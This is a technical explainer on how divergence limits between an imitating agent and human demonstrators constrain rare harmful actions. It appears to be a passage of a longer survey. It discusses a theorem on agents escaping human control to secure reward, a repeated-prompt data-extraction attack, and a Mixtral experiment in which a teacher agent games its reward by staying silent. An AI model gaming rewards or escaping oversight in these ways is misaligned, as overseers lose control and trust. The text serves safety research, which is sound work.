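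An act can be missing from the records and still be possible. If people do something one time in a million, a million independent records have a 37% chance of containing no example.

### Removing unlikely outputs from the imitator

One repair is to set the probabilities of the imitator's least likely outputs to zero and rescale the rest. If A is the set of outputs that remain, each of them becomes 1/π(A) times as likely as before. Keeping 95% of the probability therefore raises the ratio of imitator to human probability by about 5% for each remaining output. If those ratios were at most c, they are now at most about 1.05c, provided that A contains nothing the human never does.

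Hewitt and colleagues use their mixture model to determine when that condition holds. If u gets at most a fifth of the probability and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, a word outside the human's support has a probability of at most about four in a million. Deleting every word below that threshold removes all the additions. Their practical method, η-sampling, uses a higher threshold of up to about 0.0009 and lowers it when many next words are plausible. People found the long documents it generated more plausible than those from earlier truncation methods.

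This guarantee assumes that the unwanted probability is spread almost evenly, so truncation works well against hedging but does little about confident mistakes. If a model has wrongly learned to delete backups 10% of the time, that action will pass any such threshold. Further training for reward could produce this kind of error.

Truncation also deletes things that people do, like the calls to a manager that were lost in the earlier example when only 98% of the probability was kept. The common top-p method applies the same rule to words. GPT-2 large, an early language model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after an opening "Donald", so top-p with p = 0.95 deletes every other continuation. Forward KL is then infinite if people ever write one of the deleted continuations.

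### Mixing the reference with a broad distribution

The developer can instead leave the imitator alone and give the reference some probability everywhere. Let the new reference be

h′(x) = (1 − s)·h(x) + s·u(x),

where u is a broad distribution and s is small. If u gives every outcome some probability, none of the ratios π(x)/h′(x) involves a division by zero. But a cap of c against h′ promises less about the human:

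π(E) ≤ c·(1 − s)·h(E) + c·s·u(E).

The drawback is the last term, which allows actions that people never take. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, u is uniform, s is 0.001 and c is 10. An action that people never take can then have a probability of up to 10 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With a reverse KL limit of 0.01 nats against the same reference, the maximum is 0.38%. Either constraint would have ruled the action out if it had been applied against the human's own distribution.

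*Demonstration-Regularized RL* similarly smooths the demonstrator by replacing its action with a random one a fraction κ of the time. This adds 18κ/(1 − κ) to the paper's forward KL bound.

The drawback depends on what u contains. If u covers typing errors and unusual phrasings but gives deleting backups no probability, odd e-mails become acceptable and deleting backups remains forbidden. This protects only against dangers the designer thought to exclude.

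### Deriving approximate max-divergence

Approximate max-divergence, with its condition π(E) ≤ c·h(E) + δ for every event E, leaves both distributions unchanged. To find the smallest δ that works for a given c, choose E to make π(E) − c·h(E) as large as possible. An outcome increases this difference only if π(x) is greater than c·h(x), so the worst event consists of exactly those outcomes. Hence

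δ(c) = Σ max{0, π(x) − c·h(x)}.

*Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) calls this sum the hockey-stick divergence. It equals total variation at c = 1, and the ordinary cap holds when it reaches zero. For a chosen δ, approximate max-divergence is the logarithm of the smallest c that brings the sum down to δ.

An imitator might commit a harmful act with probability one in a thousand and otherwise behave like the human, with the probabilities of all other acts scaled so that the total is one. The required δ then depends on whether the human ever commits the harmful act.

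| c | Human commits it once in a million | Human never commits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000999 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.00099 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 |

Raising c eventually makes the cap loose enough for an act that the human does rarely. If the human never does something, the cap stays at zero, because c times zero is zero. So δ must be at least the total probability that the imitator gives to things the human never does.

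### The link to differential privacy

The same inequality defines differential privacy. There, as in Mironov's work, the two distributions describe published results with and without one person's record. An (ε, δ)-differentially private method satisfies the inequality for every such pair and every event, with c = e^ε, so ε is the logarithm of the cap. The explainer *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* calls the version without δ "very stringent".

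Privacy requires the condition in both directions, since either distribution might be the real one. A safety constraint on what the imitator adds to the human's behavior needs only the bound on π against h. Requiring the bound on h against π as well would limit what the imitator leaves out.

People often misinterpret δ, according to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022). It is better read as the share of the imitator's behaviour that one could change to make it obey the cap everywhere than as the probability that the cap fails, because the sum counts only the excess over the cap. In the example above, with a human rate of one in a million and c = 999, the harmful act breaks the cap and happens one time in a thousand, yet δ is only one in a million.

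### How small δ has to be

Those changes could all concern one disaster, so δ leaves the same loophole as a total variation limit. Differential privacy also has this loophole. Publishing the complete record of one randomly chosen person from a database of n people satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although that person has no privacy left. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) therefore advises a very small δ, but a relatively large ε can still give meaningful protection.

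The same advice applies to imitators. With c = 10 and δ = 0.001, the limit on a one-in-a-billion act is just over one in a thousand, and almost all of that comes from δ. Lowering δ to 10^-8 reduces the limit to two in 100 million. In general, δ should be no larger than c·h(E) for the rarest catastrophe of concern, and preferably smaller than h(E). If people never commit the act, the limit is δ, so the designer has to choose δ based on how much harm the act would do. δ doesn't have to be added once for each danger, because the inequality also applies to the event that any one of them happens.

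Harmless additions count toward δ just as harmful ones do. If 1% of an imitator's messages contain a string that no person could produce, δ must be at least 0.01, which is a million times larger than 10^-8. Approximate max-divergence therefore can't replace the other repairs. It is most useful after truncation or a comparison of finished text has removed nearly all the harmless additions.

### When an infinite value is useful

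Tolerant measures always give a finite number, but that number can be misleading. Total variation is 0.001 whether an imitator gives probability 0.001 to a misspelling the human never makes or to an act no human could carry out. Reverse KL is infinite in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them either. When it is infinite, it also can't show which of two flawed imitators is safer, or whether training is improving either of them.

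A constraint can be impossible to satisfy if the reference gives too many actions zero probability. Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the human, so an action gets zero if even one model gives it zero. If the models disagree enough, every action has probability zero and no policy has a finite divergence from the reference. Cohen and colleagues would then let the agent decline to act and ask a person for help.

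The alarm is correct when the agent has a power that the demonstrators lacked. Records from workers who couldn't delete backups contain no evidence about how often they would have deleted them if they could. Smoothing the reference would fill that gap with an arbitrary number. A designer would do better to take the delete command away from the agent, or to collect records from people who have it.

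## How do the guarantees change over a long run of actions?

An agent that answers e-mail or drives a car takes thousands of actions, and each one changes the situations it meets later. The demonstrator and the imitator act in the same world, so the chance of a given reply or a given red light is the same for both once the history is fixed. When we divide the probability of a whole run under π by its probability under h, those chances cancel and leave

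π(run)/h(run) = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_t,

where t is the number of actions and each r is the likelihood ratio for one action, given everything that happened before it.

### The composition rules

If the probability ratio for a single action never exceeds c, whatever the history, the ratio for a run of t actions is at most c^t. Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so the bounds for the single actions add up over the run.

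For KL, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging the sum gives the chain rule:

KL(π‖h) over the run = sum over steps of the average of KL(π‖h) at that step.

This is an equality, and the average is over histories that the imitator produces. The same rule holds for forward KL, but with histories that the demonstrator produces, so forward KL doesn't measure what the imitator does in situations that people never reach. The bound for the run still holds, because it already allows for any behavior after the imitator leaves the paths that people take.

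If the total variation between the human's and the imitator's next-action distributions is at most ε after every history, we can link their random choices so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − ε for as long as their histories agree. They then pick the same first t actions with probability at least (1 − ε)^t, so the total variation over the run is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is never more than tε.

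Limits on the Rényi divergence of each action add up over a run, provided they hold after every history. The divergence of order a depends on the sum of π^a·h^(1−a) over all runs. If the divergence of the last action is at most ε after every history, summing over that action first multiplies each history's contribution by at most exp((a − 1)ε). We can take this factor outside the sum and repeat the step for the previous action.

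An average over the imitator's histories isn't enough for Rényi divergence, because histories with a large ratio count for far more in the sum than their probability under the imitator. In the earlier example, where an imitator raises a one-in-a-million act to one in a thousand, that act supplies half of the sum at order 2, so whatever the imitator does afterwards counts as if it happened half the time.

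Under approximate max-divergence, the multiplicative cap compounds as it does under max-divergence, and the additive allowance δ grows linearly with the number of actions t, so π(E) ≤ c^t·h(E) + tδ. A δ of 10^-8 per action adds up to 10^-4 after 10,000 actions.

### Ten thousand actions at 0.001 each

Suppose a limit of 0.001 holds after every history and the imitator takes 10,000 actions. The table gives upper limits on its probability of two kinds of disaster. The first is any event that people bring about in one run in a million. The second occurs if, even once during the run, the imitator takes an act that people take at most once in a billion actions, whatever the situation.

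| Measure | Total for the run | One-in-a-million event | One-in-a-billion act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 10 by simple addition | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Forward KL | 10 nats | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Reverse KL | 10 nats | 76% | 62% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 10 nats | 15% | 1.0% |
| Rényi, order 10 | 10 nats | 3.2% | 0.005% |
| Cap | 10 nats, a ratio of about 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.001% |

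If total variation is at most 0.001 per action, adding the per-action bounds gives 1 after 1,000 actions, which rules nothing out. The side-by-side argument gives a tighter bound of 0.63 at that point, but by 10,000 actions the two bounds are almost equal.

The cap limits the chance of the single act much more tightly than its ratio of 22,000 suggests. The imitator's chance of taking the act at any one step is at most 1.001 in a billion, so its chance over 10,000 steps is at most about one in 100,000, nearly the same as for people. The ratio matters for harm that builds up over many steps, such as moving money out of an account in amounts too small to notice.

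But the last column assumes that people would avoid the act in every situation the imitator might reach. People almost never wipe a server, but many would if it seemed infected. An imitator that encounters apparently infected servers more often than people do will wipe more servers, so the ratios from the earlier steps must be counted too.

An imitator can reach these totals without doing anything strange, through an omission too small to matter in any single case. Say the customer-service worker calls a manager in one case in a thousand, and the imitator never does. Each of the imitator's actions has a ratio of about 1.001, and total variation, reverse KL and max-divergence are all about 0.001 per case. Over 10,000 cases, the worker has a chance of about one in 22,000 of never calling a manager, while the imitator is certain never to call one.

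To keep the whole run within a cap of 10, the limit per action must be 0.00023 nats. If total variation were the only bound, keeping the probability of a one-in-a-million event from more than doubling would require a limit of about 10^-10 per action.

### When small differences cancel

The imitator that never calls a manager is a bad case because its ratio exceeds 1 at every step. Suppose instead that the ratio is always at most 0.1% above or below 1. The imitator then does some things slightly more often than people and others slightly less often, and these differences largely cancel over a run.

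The reverse KL per action is then at most about half the square of 0.001, or 0.0000005 nats, which comes to 0.005 nats after 10,000 actions. The logarithm of the run's ratio behaves like a random walk with steps of at most 0.001, so it typically strays by about 0.1. A standard bound on such walks (Hoeffding's inequality) gives

π(E) ≤ 2·h(E) + 10^-10

for every event over the run. That is a huge improvement on a factor of 22,000. Work on differential privacy uses the same argument under the name of advanced composition. It requires a limit on omissions as well as on additions, which an ordinary cap does not supply, and it only delays the growth. After a few million actions, the accumulated divergence is again more than a nat.

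### Copying a text one bit at a time

Someone who can query a model repeatedly can exploit that growth. Aloni Cohen (2026) proves this in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* for near access-freeness, the copyright standard that caps the ratio of a model's output probabilities to those of a "safe" model separately for each prompt. However small the cap, some models satisfy it and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set word for word.

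In his construction, the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss. The real model does the same, except that when the prompt is a number j, it biases the coin slightly towards the j-th bit of the training data. With a bias of β, the likelier side has probability ½(1 + β), which is 1 + β times its probability under the safe model, so the cap holds. The user asks for each bit many times and takes the majority answer.

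The number of prompts needed per bit grows as 1/β², where β is the cap in nats. For a passage of 1,000 characters (8,000 bits) and a 99% chance of getting every bit right, a cap of 0.1 nats requires about 2,500 prompts per bit, or 20 million in total. A cap of 0.001 nats requires over 200 billion, more than most users could send. At 0.69 nats the model can output each bit directly, so 8,000 prompts are enough. Coin tosses alone would reproduce the passage with probability 2^−8000.

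The model in this proof is designed to leak its data, and nobody would train one like it by accident. But the result shows that a per-prompt cap does not guarantee a limit on what a user obtains over many prompts.

A second theorem in the same paper requires only one prompt. It strengthens the earlier example in which the minimum rule of Vyas and colleagues failed to remove a passage memorised by one of two models. If one model always answers a description of a book's ideas with the book's text, the combined model reproduces the book with certainty. The method allows this because its cap varies by prompt.

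Aloni Cohen also discusses an experimental attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who prompted an image model repeatedly and kept the output closest to a target picture. Repetition raised the success rate from 0.40% to 13.64% with the picture's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with prompts written for the attack. He considers this good evidence of a weakness, though the version of the filter they tested differed from the published one and did not enforce a fixed cap.

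His remedy is to compare what the user finally produces with what the same user would have produced using a model trained without the work. Differentially private training supports this comparison, because asking the trained model more questions cannot increase its dependence on any one training item. However, the data must meet a demanding condition that no copyrighted work leaves traces in more than one training item. The bound also grows with the number of copyrighted works in the training set.

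### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

If an imitator keeps learning as it acts, and its errors shrink fast enough, its total error need not grow by the same amount at every step. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a world that never resets. Earlier theory assumed that the learner could start afresh after each episode, for example that a driving agent would get a new car after every crash. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that, even with resets, an imitator with an error rate of ε per action in the demonstrator's own situations can accumulate an error of as much as t²ε over an episode of t actions, since one mistake may put it in a position where all its later actions are wrong.

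The imitator of Cohen and colleagues starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, finite or countably infinite, and gives each a prior weight. Whenever the human acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it then does the following:

1. It ranks the models by current weight, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
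2. For every available action, it takes the lowest probability that any kept model gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability θ it asks the human to choose.

For example, suppose two models remain. One assigns probability 0.90 to the customer-service worker answering, 0.099 to passing the case on and 0.001 to deleting the record. The other assigns 0.85, 0.15 and 0. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, which are 0.85, 0.099 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 5.1% of the time. It never deletes a record on its own, because one plausible model of the worker gives that action probability 0.

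Now suppose that the true demonstrator is among the kept models. The lowest probability for an action x is then at most h(x). The human also chooses x in a share θ·h(x) of cases, when asked. Together,

π(x) ≤ h(x) + θ·h(x) = (1 + θ)·h(x).

This caps the likelihood ratio, and the cap tightens as the imitator becomes more certain. In the example, if the first model is true, passing the case on has the largest ratio, 1.051.

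### Why the divergence grows as t^(2/3)

Everything now depends on how fast θ falls. Cohen and colleagues first study a predictor that sees every human action, and show that the squares of its leftover probability have a finite expected sum. The imitator sees a human action only when it asks, which happens with probability θ. That extra factor turns the squares into cubes, and their first theorem is

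expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ s, where s = N·α^(−3)·(24/w + 12).

Here N is the number of available actions and w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator. The imitator may never stop asking questions, but it asks them less and less often. For example, if θ fell as one over the square root of the step number, the cubes of θ would add up to about 2.6, while the imitator would still ask roughly 2,000 questions over a million actions.

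The cap assumes that the true demonstrator stays among the kept models. The second theorem shows that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true model's weight, which starts at 1/w and never rises in expectation, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. The third theorem shows that in runs where the true demonstrator is always kept, the imitator's probabilities of taking each action unaided converge to the human's, in the sense that the cubes of the total error also have a finite expected sum.

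The fourth theorem bounds reverse KL over the run. The cap keeps the divergence of each action below log(1 + θ), which is at most θ, and the chain rule adds these up. A sum of t numbers whose cubes add up to s is at most s^(1/3)·t^(2/3), which gives

KL(π‖h) over t actions ≤ about s^(1/3)·t^(2/3),

with small corrections for leaving out the runs in which the true model drops off the list. A fixed limit per action would give growth proportional to t. Here the average divergence per action falls towards zero, although the total may still grow without limit. (An outline of one proof in the paper gives the growth of the summed query probability as t², but the derivation itself yields t^(2/3).)

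### Preserving unlikeliness

The fifth theorem is about rare events. Let B be a bad event within the first t actions, let p be its probability when the human acts throughout, and let D be the part of B in which the true model stays on the list. Then

π(D) ≤ t²s / (log[t²s/(27p)] − 3·log log[1 + t^(2/3)s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3))])³.

As p falls to zero, so does the bound, but only as one over the cube of log(1/p). That looks odd for an imitator whose every action obeys a ratio cap close to 1. The trouble is that the first theorem limits θ on average over all runs, and the bad event might occur precisely in the runs where the imitator is unusually unsure. If D has probability π(D), the expected sum of θ³ within D can be as large as s/π(D). Putting this into the product of the caps gives

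π(D) ≤ p · exp(t^(2/3)·(s/π(D))^(1/3)),

and solving for π(D) produces the theorem. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence polylogarithmic. It still improves on the reverse KL bound. Feeding the fourth theorem into the earlier formula for rare events gives roughly t^(2/3)s^(1/3)/log(1/p), and the fifth theorem gives roughly the cube of that, which is smaller whenever the bound is below 1.

The constants in the guarantees are a separate issue. Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The agent picks "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature, which gives 531,441 possible models. A client quits when the evidence that the recommendations follow the wrong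 pattern exceeds 100 to 1.

In 20 trials of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per trial, with a spread of about 53, and no client quit. Only about three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so the human made roughly 4% of the recommendations and the imitator made the rest.

For the same problem, with equal prior weights and the α of 10^-14 that they used, s is about 2 × 10^50. The fifth theorem then gives no information about an event over the 32,768 steps unless the event's probability under the human is below exp(−6 × 10^19). A cruder argument gives a much stronger bound. Since θ is never above 1, no action's ratio exceeds 2, so π(D) ≤ 2^t·p. The theorem's bound becomes tighter than this one only after more than 10^50 actions.

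So the theorem shows that an imitator can keep unlikely events unlikely in a world without resets, though it gives no usable figure for any real system. The toy result is encouraging, but the worst outcome in it was a lost client, and the list was built to include the true demonstrator.

### What the theorems assume

The true demonstrator has to be among the models. Cohen and colleagues admit this is infeasible in many settings, since a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. They suggest that if the model closest to the demonstrator rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will probably cause it rarely too, but they don't prove this.

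The guarantee also depends on choosing α well, because α/w is an additive allowance, like δ in approximate max-divergence. The bound covers D, and the rest of the bad event can have a probability of up to α/w. In the toy problem this is about five in a billion, and making it ten times smaller multiplies s by a thousand. The recommended α is a few orders of magnitude below w, but w is unknown and has to be estimated, and the paper gives no general method.

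If α is a fixed fraction of w, s grows as the fourth power of 1/w, so it becomes very large when the list is long. Cohen and colleagues propose letting the human act alone at first, then using the resulting weights as the prior. This helps if most wrong models soon make different predictions from the true one, but it helps little if each of them differs from the true one only in a single rare situation. Emergencies may be situations of this kind.

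The fourth and fifth theorems also assume that neither the environment nor the human reacts to whether a person or the machine chose an action. A customer who behaves differently on learning that a bot wrote the reply would violate this assumption.

### Bounds that do not mention the length of the run

A different line of work gets rid of the horizon, the number of actions in a run, by treating each complete run as one sample. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the central result, due to Foster and colleagues. Take a finite set of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's, and choose the one that gives the recorded runs the highest probability. With n recorded runs, and with probability at least 1 − δ′,

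H² ≤ constant × log(number of candidates/δ′) / n,

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions over whole runs, ½ Σ (√π − √h)². Ordinary imitation training already maximises this probability, since the log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions.

The formula contains no t. Keeping the divergence small over a long run requires a tiny divergence at each step, and longer recordings provide the extra data needed to achieve this, so the formula is consistent with the composition rules.

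The guarantee is additive, however. The Rényi divergence of order ½ equals −2·log(1 − H²), where H is the Hellinger distance. For an event that people never cause, this gives π(E) ≤ 1 − (1 − H²)², or about 2H². With a million candidates, 99% confidence and a constant of 1, 10,000 recorded runs would limit the probability of such an event to about 0.4%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 37 million runs. The result is therefore most useful when the total loss over a run has a modest maximum, which is the case Foster and colleagues apply it to.

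It also fails if the aim is to match people at their best. Sriraman and colleagues study a demonstrator who follows a good policy except for a share η of actions, which come from a noisy source. To compete with the good policy using recordings alone, a learner needs a number of runs that grows roughly as (1 − η)^(−t), where t is the number of actions in a run. Over 10,000 actions, this factor is about 22,000 for η = 0.001 and more than 10^43 for η = 0.01.

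A learner that can act and ask the noisy demonstrator what they would have done at each step needs a number of examples that grows only as a power of t. The bounds for this interactive method also use Hellinger distance or KL, taken over the situations that the learner itself reaches. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics problems, the method did about as well as training on recordings when the demonstrator was noise-free, and much better when the demonstrator was noisy.

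*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) comes closer to the imitator that asks for help. The learner has recordings of an expert in one environment and has to act in another, where it can see which situations the expert meets but not what the expert does. It follows one policy that fits the recordings and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that fit equally well would take a different action.

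A few rivals are enough. If we draw K rivals and one further challenger at random from the same pool, then by symmetry the probability that the challenger is the first of the K + 1 to disagree is at most 1/(K + 1). So the learner nearly always stops before it departs from what the true expert would do, even though nobody knows which policy is the expert's.

For deterministic policies, the amount of data required doesn't depend on the horizon if the total cost of a run is bounded. Two random policies may differ slightly at every step without any single step looking alarming, so Goel and colleagues add up the Hellinger distances along the run and stop when the total reaches a set limit. This guarantee is also additive, because it limits only the extra cost before stopping.

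All of these results are for choices from a list, such as words or menu commands, rather than continuous quantities such as steering angles or motor torques. If the human always turns the wheel by exactly 10 degrees and the imitator by 10.001, they never choose the same number, so the total variation is 1 and KL is infinite in both directions. Adding Gaussian noise to both angles makes KL finite, but it can still be large. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0001 degrees, the two angles are ten standard deviations apart and the KL is 50 nats per action.

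*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) accordingly describes the horizon-free guarantee as vacuous for continuous actions, even with a deterministic expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove a stronger result for systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In some of these systems, any imitator that is also smooth and deterministic makes larger errors in use than on the expert's recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

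This happens because the recordings can fit two different systems, each with its own expert, and imitating one expert destabilises the other's system. Simchowitz and colleagues find that less simple imitators can avoid the problem, for example by committing to several actions at a time. Recordings can also prevent it if the expert's behaviour varies enough to show how to recover from small errors.

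## Does a bound against a learned model of the human hold for the human?

Nobody can calculate h for a real person, so developers compare the imitator with a human model m, a predictor trained on records of what people did. A bound against m is useful only if m is close to h, and the choice of divergence determines whether the imitator's closeness to m and m's closeness to h combine into a bound against h.

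### Chaining two bounds

They add up for total variation. For any event, the gap between π(E) and h(E) is at most the gap between π(E) and m(E) plus the gap between m(E) and h(E). Hence

TV(π, h) ≤ TV(π, m) + TV(m, h),

which is the triangle inequality. If both distances on the right are 0.01, the imitator is within 0.02 of the human.

KL has no such rule. In the earlier two-outcome example from Cohen and colleagues, the human never takes a particular act. If the model and the imitator both take it with probability 0.005, then KL(π‖m) is zero and KL(h‖m) is 0.005 nats, but KL(π‖h) is infinite.

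Reversing the second divergence doesn't solve this. Suppose the model takes an act one time in a million, and the human takes it so rarely that KL(m‖h) is 0.01 nats. The log-ratio log(m/h) for that act can be as large as 10,000, because KL(m‖h) weights it by only one in a million. An imitator within 0.01 nats of m can take the act 0.16% of the time, which puts it about 16 nats from the human.

For measures built on ratios, we can split π/h into (π/m)·(m/h). If m(x) ≤ c·h(x) for every outcome, the second factor never exceeds c, so

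D_a(π‖h) ≤ D_a(π‖m) + log c.

Bai and colleagues list this as the weak triangle inequality, valid at every order from reverse KL to max-divergence. It is weak because it requires a cap on the second link. At finite orders above 1, a cap on the first link also works. Mironov gives a general version that requires no cap on either link if both limits hold at higher orders than the conclusion. The table uses order 2 for these cases.

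| Limit on π against m | Limit on m against h | Consequence for π against h |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation ε₁ | Total variation ε₂ | Total variation ε₁ + ε₂ |
| Reverse KL | KL in either direction | No limit on reverse KL |
| Reverse KL ε | Cap c | Reverse KL ε + log c |
| Cap c₁ | Cap c₂ | Cap c₁·c₂ |
| Cap c | Order 2, ε | Order 2, 2·log c + ε |
| Order 4, ε₁ | Order 3, ε₂ | Order 2, 1.5·ε₁ + ε₂ |
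| Cap c₁ with allowance δ₁ | Cap c₂ with allowance δ₂ | Cap c₁·c₂ with allowance δ₁ + c₁·δ₂ |

Even when KL(π‖h) is infinite, we can bound the probability of a single event by chaining the bounds through the model. Suppose the human takes an act one time in a million and KL(h‖m) is 0.001 nats. The model then takes the act at most about 0.1% of the time, and an imitator with KL(π‖m) of at most 0.01 nats takes it at most 0.82% of the time. If KL(π‖h) were at most 0.01 nats instead, the bound would be 0.16%. If the human takes the act only one time in a trillion, this direct bound falls to 0.05%, but the chained bound stays at 0.82%. The chained guarantee is therefore additive, even though the limit on the imitator is a reverse KL.

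### The direction that training controls

Imitation training reduces KL(h‖m), which mainly penalizes the model for giving too little probability to things people do. But the chaining rules require a limit on how much probability the model gives to things people don't do.

A Bayesian human model shows how lopsided the result can be. It averages the predictions of many candidate models, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights as records come in. If the true demonstrator is a candidate with prior weight w, the average contains w·h(x), so m(x) ≥ w·h(x) for every run x. Rearranged, this is

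h(x) ≤ m(x)/w.

That caps the likelihood ratio h(x)/m(x) over runs of any length, but nothing comparable limits m(x)/h(x). With w at one in a million, KL(h‖m) is at most 13.8 nats over the model's lifetime. The average per action soon becomes tiny, which makes m an excellent predictor of people.

### Why unfamiliar situations are the weak point

Suppose the customer-service company moves to new software that no worker has used. A careful predictor should be unsure what workers will do with it, so it should give some probability to many things they would never do. An optimiser can then pick whichever of these earns the most reward.

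Cohen and colleagues make this precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor whose candidates are all the computable ways of predicting a sequence. Each candidate is a program with a prior weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits, so simple behaviour gets more probability than complicated behaviour. This predictor is the human model m, and an agent tries to maximise a utility function U while staying close to m.

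Let K stand for the length of the shortest program that computes something, and let E be an unprecedented event, one that has never happened before. Their Theorem 1 concerns the moment when E occurs. For any target value v below the best achievable, some policy scores above v, and its reverse KL from m over the rest of the run is at most Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·m(history)) + d.

The constant d covers the code for a tree search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The third term is the length of a program for one number, which determines when the search for a policy may stop. In nats, the limit is Δ·log 2, or about 0.69Δ. (The printed theorem divides by log 2, but the derivation multiplies by it.)

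The proof builds the dangerous policy into the human model:

1. Take any candidate program for predicting the human. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts near-optimal pursuit of U.
2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer than the first, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times as large.
3. Before E happens, the two programs give identical predictions. No amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
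4. Doing this for every candidate shows that, when E happens, programs that predict near-optimal pursuit of U hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The model m therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it.

The bound does not depend on the demonstrator's character. It would be the same even if the people in the records would certainly never act that way.

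Step 5 caps the likelihood ratio of the policy to m at 2^Δ. The limit of Δ·log 2 nats therefore holds at every Rényi order and for max-divergence, so a developer can't remove the problem by choosing a stricter measure. The measure still matters when the budget is smaller than Δ·log 2 nats. Suppose m gives the near-optimal behaviour a probability of 2^(−100) (69 nats). With a budget of 10 nats, reverse KL allows the agent to behave that way with probability about 0.15, while a 10-nat cap on the log likelihood ratio allows it with probability about 2 × 10^-26.

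Whether near-optimal behaviour is dangerous depends on the task. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure maximal reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward. They assume that only such unsafe strategies achieve near-maximal reward, and that the agent is clever enough to find them. K(U) is small because a very short program can add up the rewards.

The unprecedented event also doesn't need to happen right away. KL adds up over a run, so an agent with a single lifetime budget can imitate m closely until a suitable event occurs, then use the budget it has saved.

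More training data helps little. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and its only effect is that the events that haven't happened yet are more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It grows this slowly because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, "the trillionth action" is unprecedented until it happens, and a short program can recognise it. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

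How much this should worry a developer depends on Δ, which Cohen and colleagues don't calculate. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, the limit would be 693 nats. A lifetime budget of 20 nats would be far too small to guarantee that the agent could use that policy, but a budget that grows by 0.001 nats per action would be large enough after 693,000 actions. A real model may also assign some bad behaviours much higher probability than this worst-case calculation guarantees.

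### A teacher who learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for such behaviours in the open language model Mixtral-8x7B, using the base version, which only predicts text. They set up a conversation in which the agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote a student's. A separate model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Mixtral also served as the human model m. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

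They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. They therefore built the limit into the agent, giving it a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, which it learned how to use. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

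An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing, which led the student to reply with nothing. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After several silent exchanges, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. For an agent with 10 nats, the limit was too tight to change the spacing or ensure silence every time, but it used nearly all 10 nats on empty replies and had moderate success.

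Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total budgets the same. Although this halved the divergence allowed per token, the teacher's share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. Once the agent has used the divergence needed to switch to silence, a longer conversation just contains more silence. For this reason, they advise developers to track total KL.

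They also used another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons each teacher won, with 95% margins of 2.2 to 5.1 percentage points.

| Teachers compared | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats v. Mixtral | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10 nats v. Mixtral | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

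The agents stayed within their budgets against Mixtral, but Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent playing a teacher was probably more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict. The agent repeatedly met remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If a teacher always behaves in some way and people do so with probability p, the teacher is at least log(1/p) nats from those people, which exceeds 10 nats when p is below one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even that share of real teaching conversations would feature a teacher who behaved like the agent.

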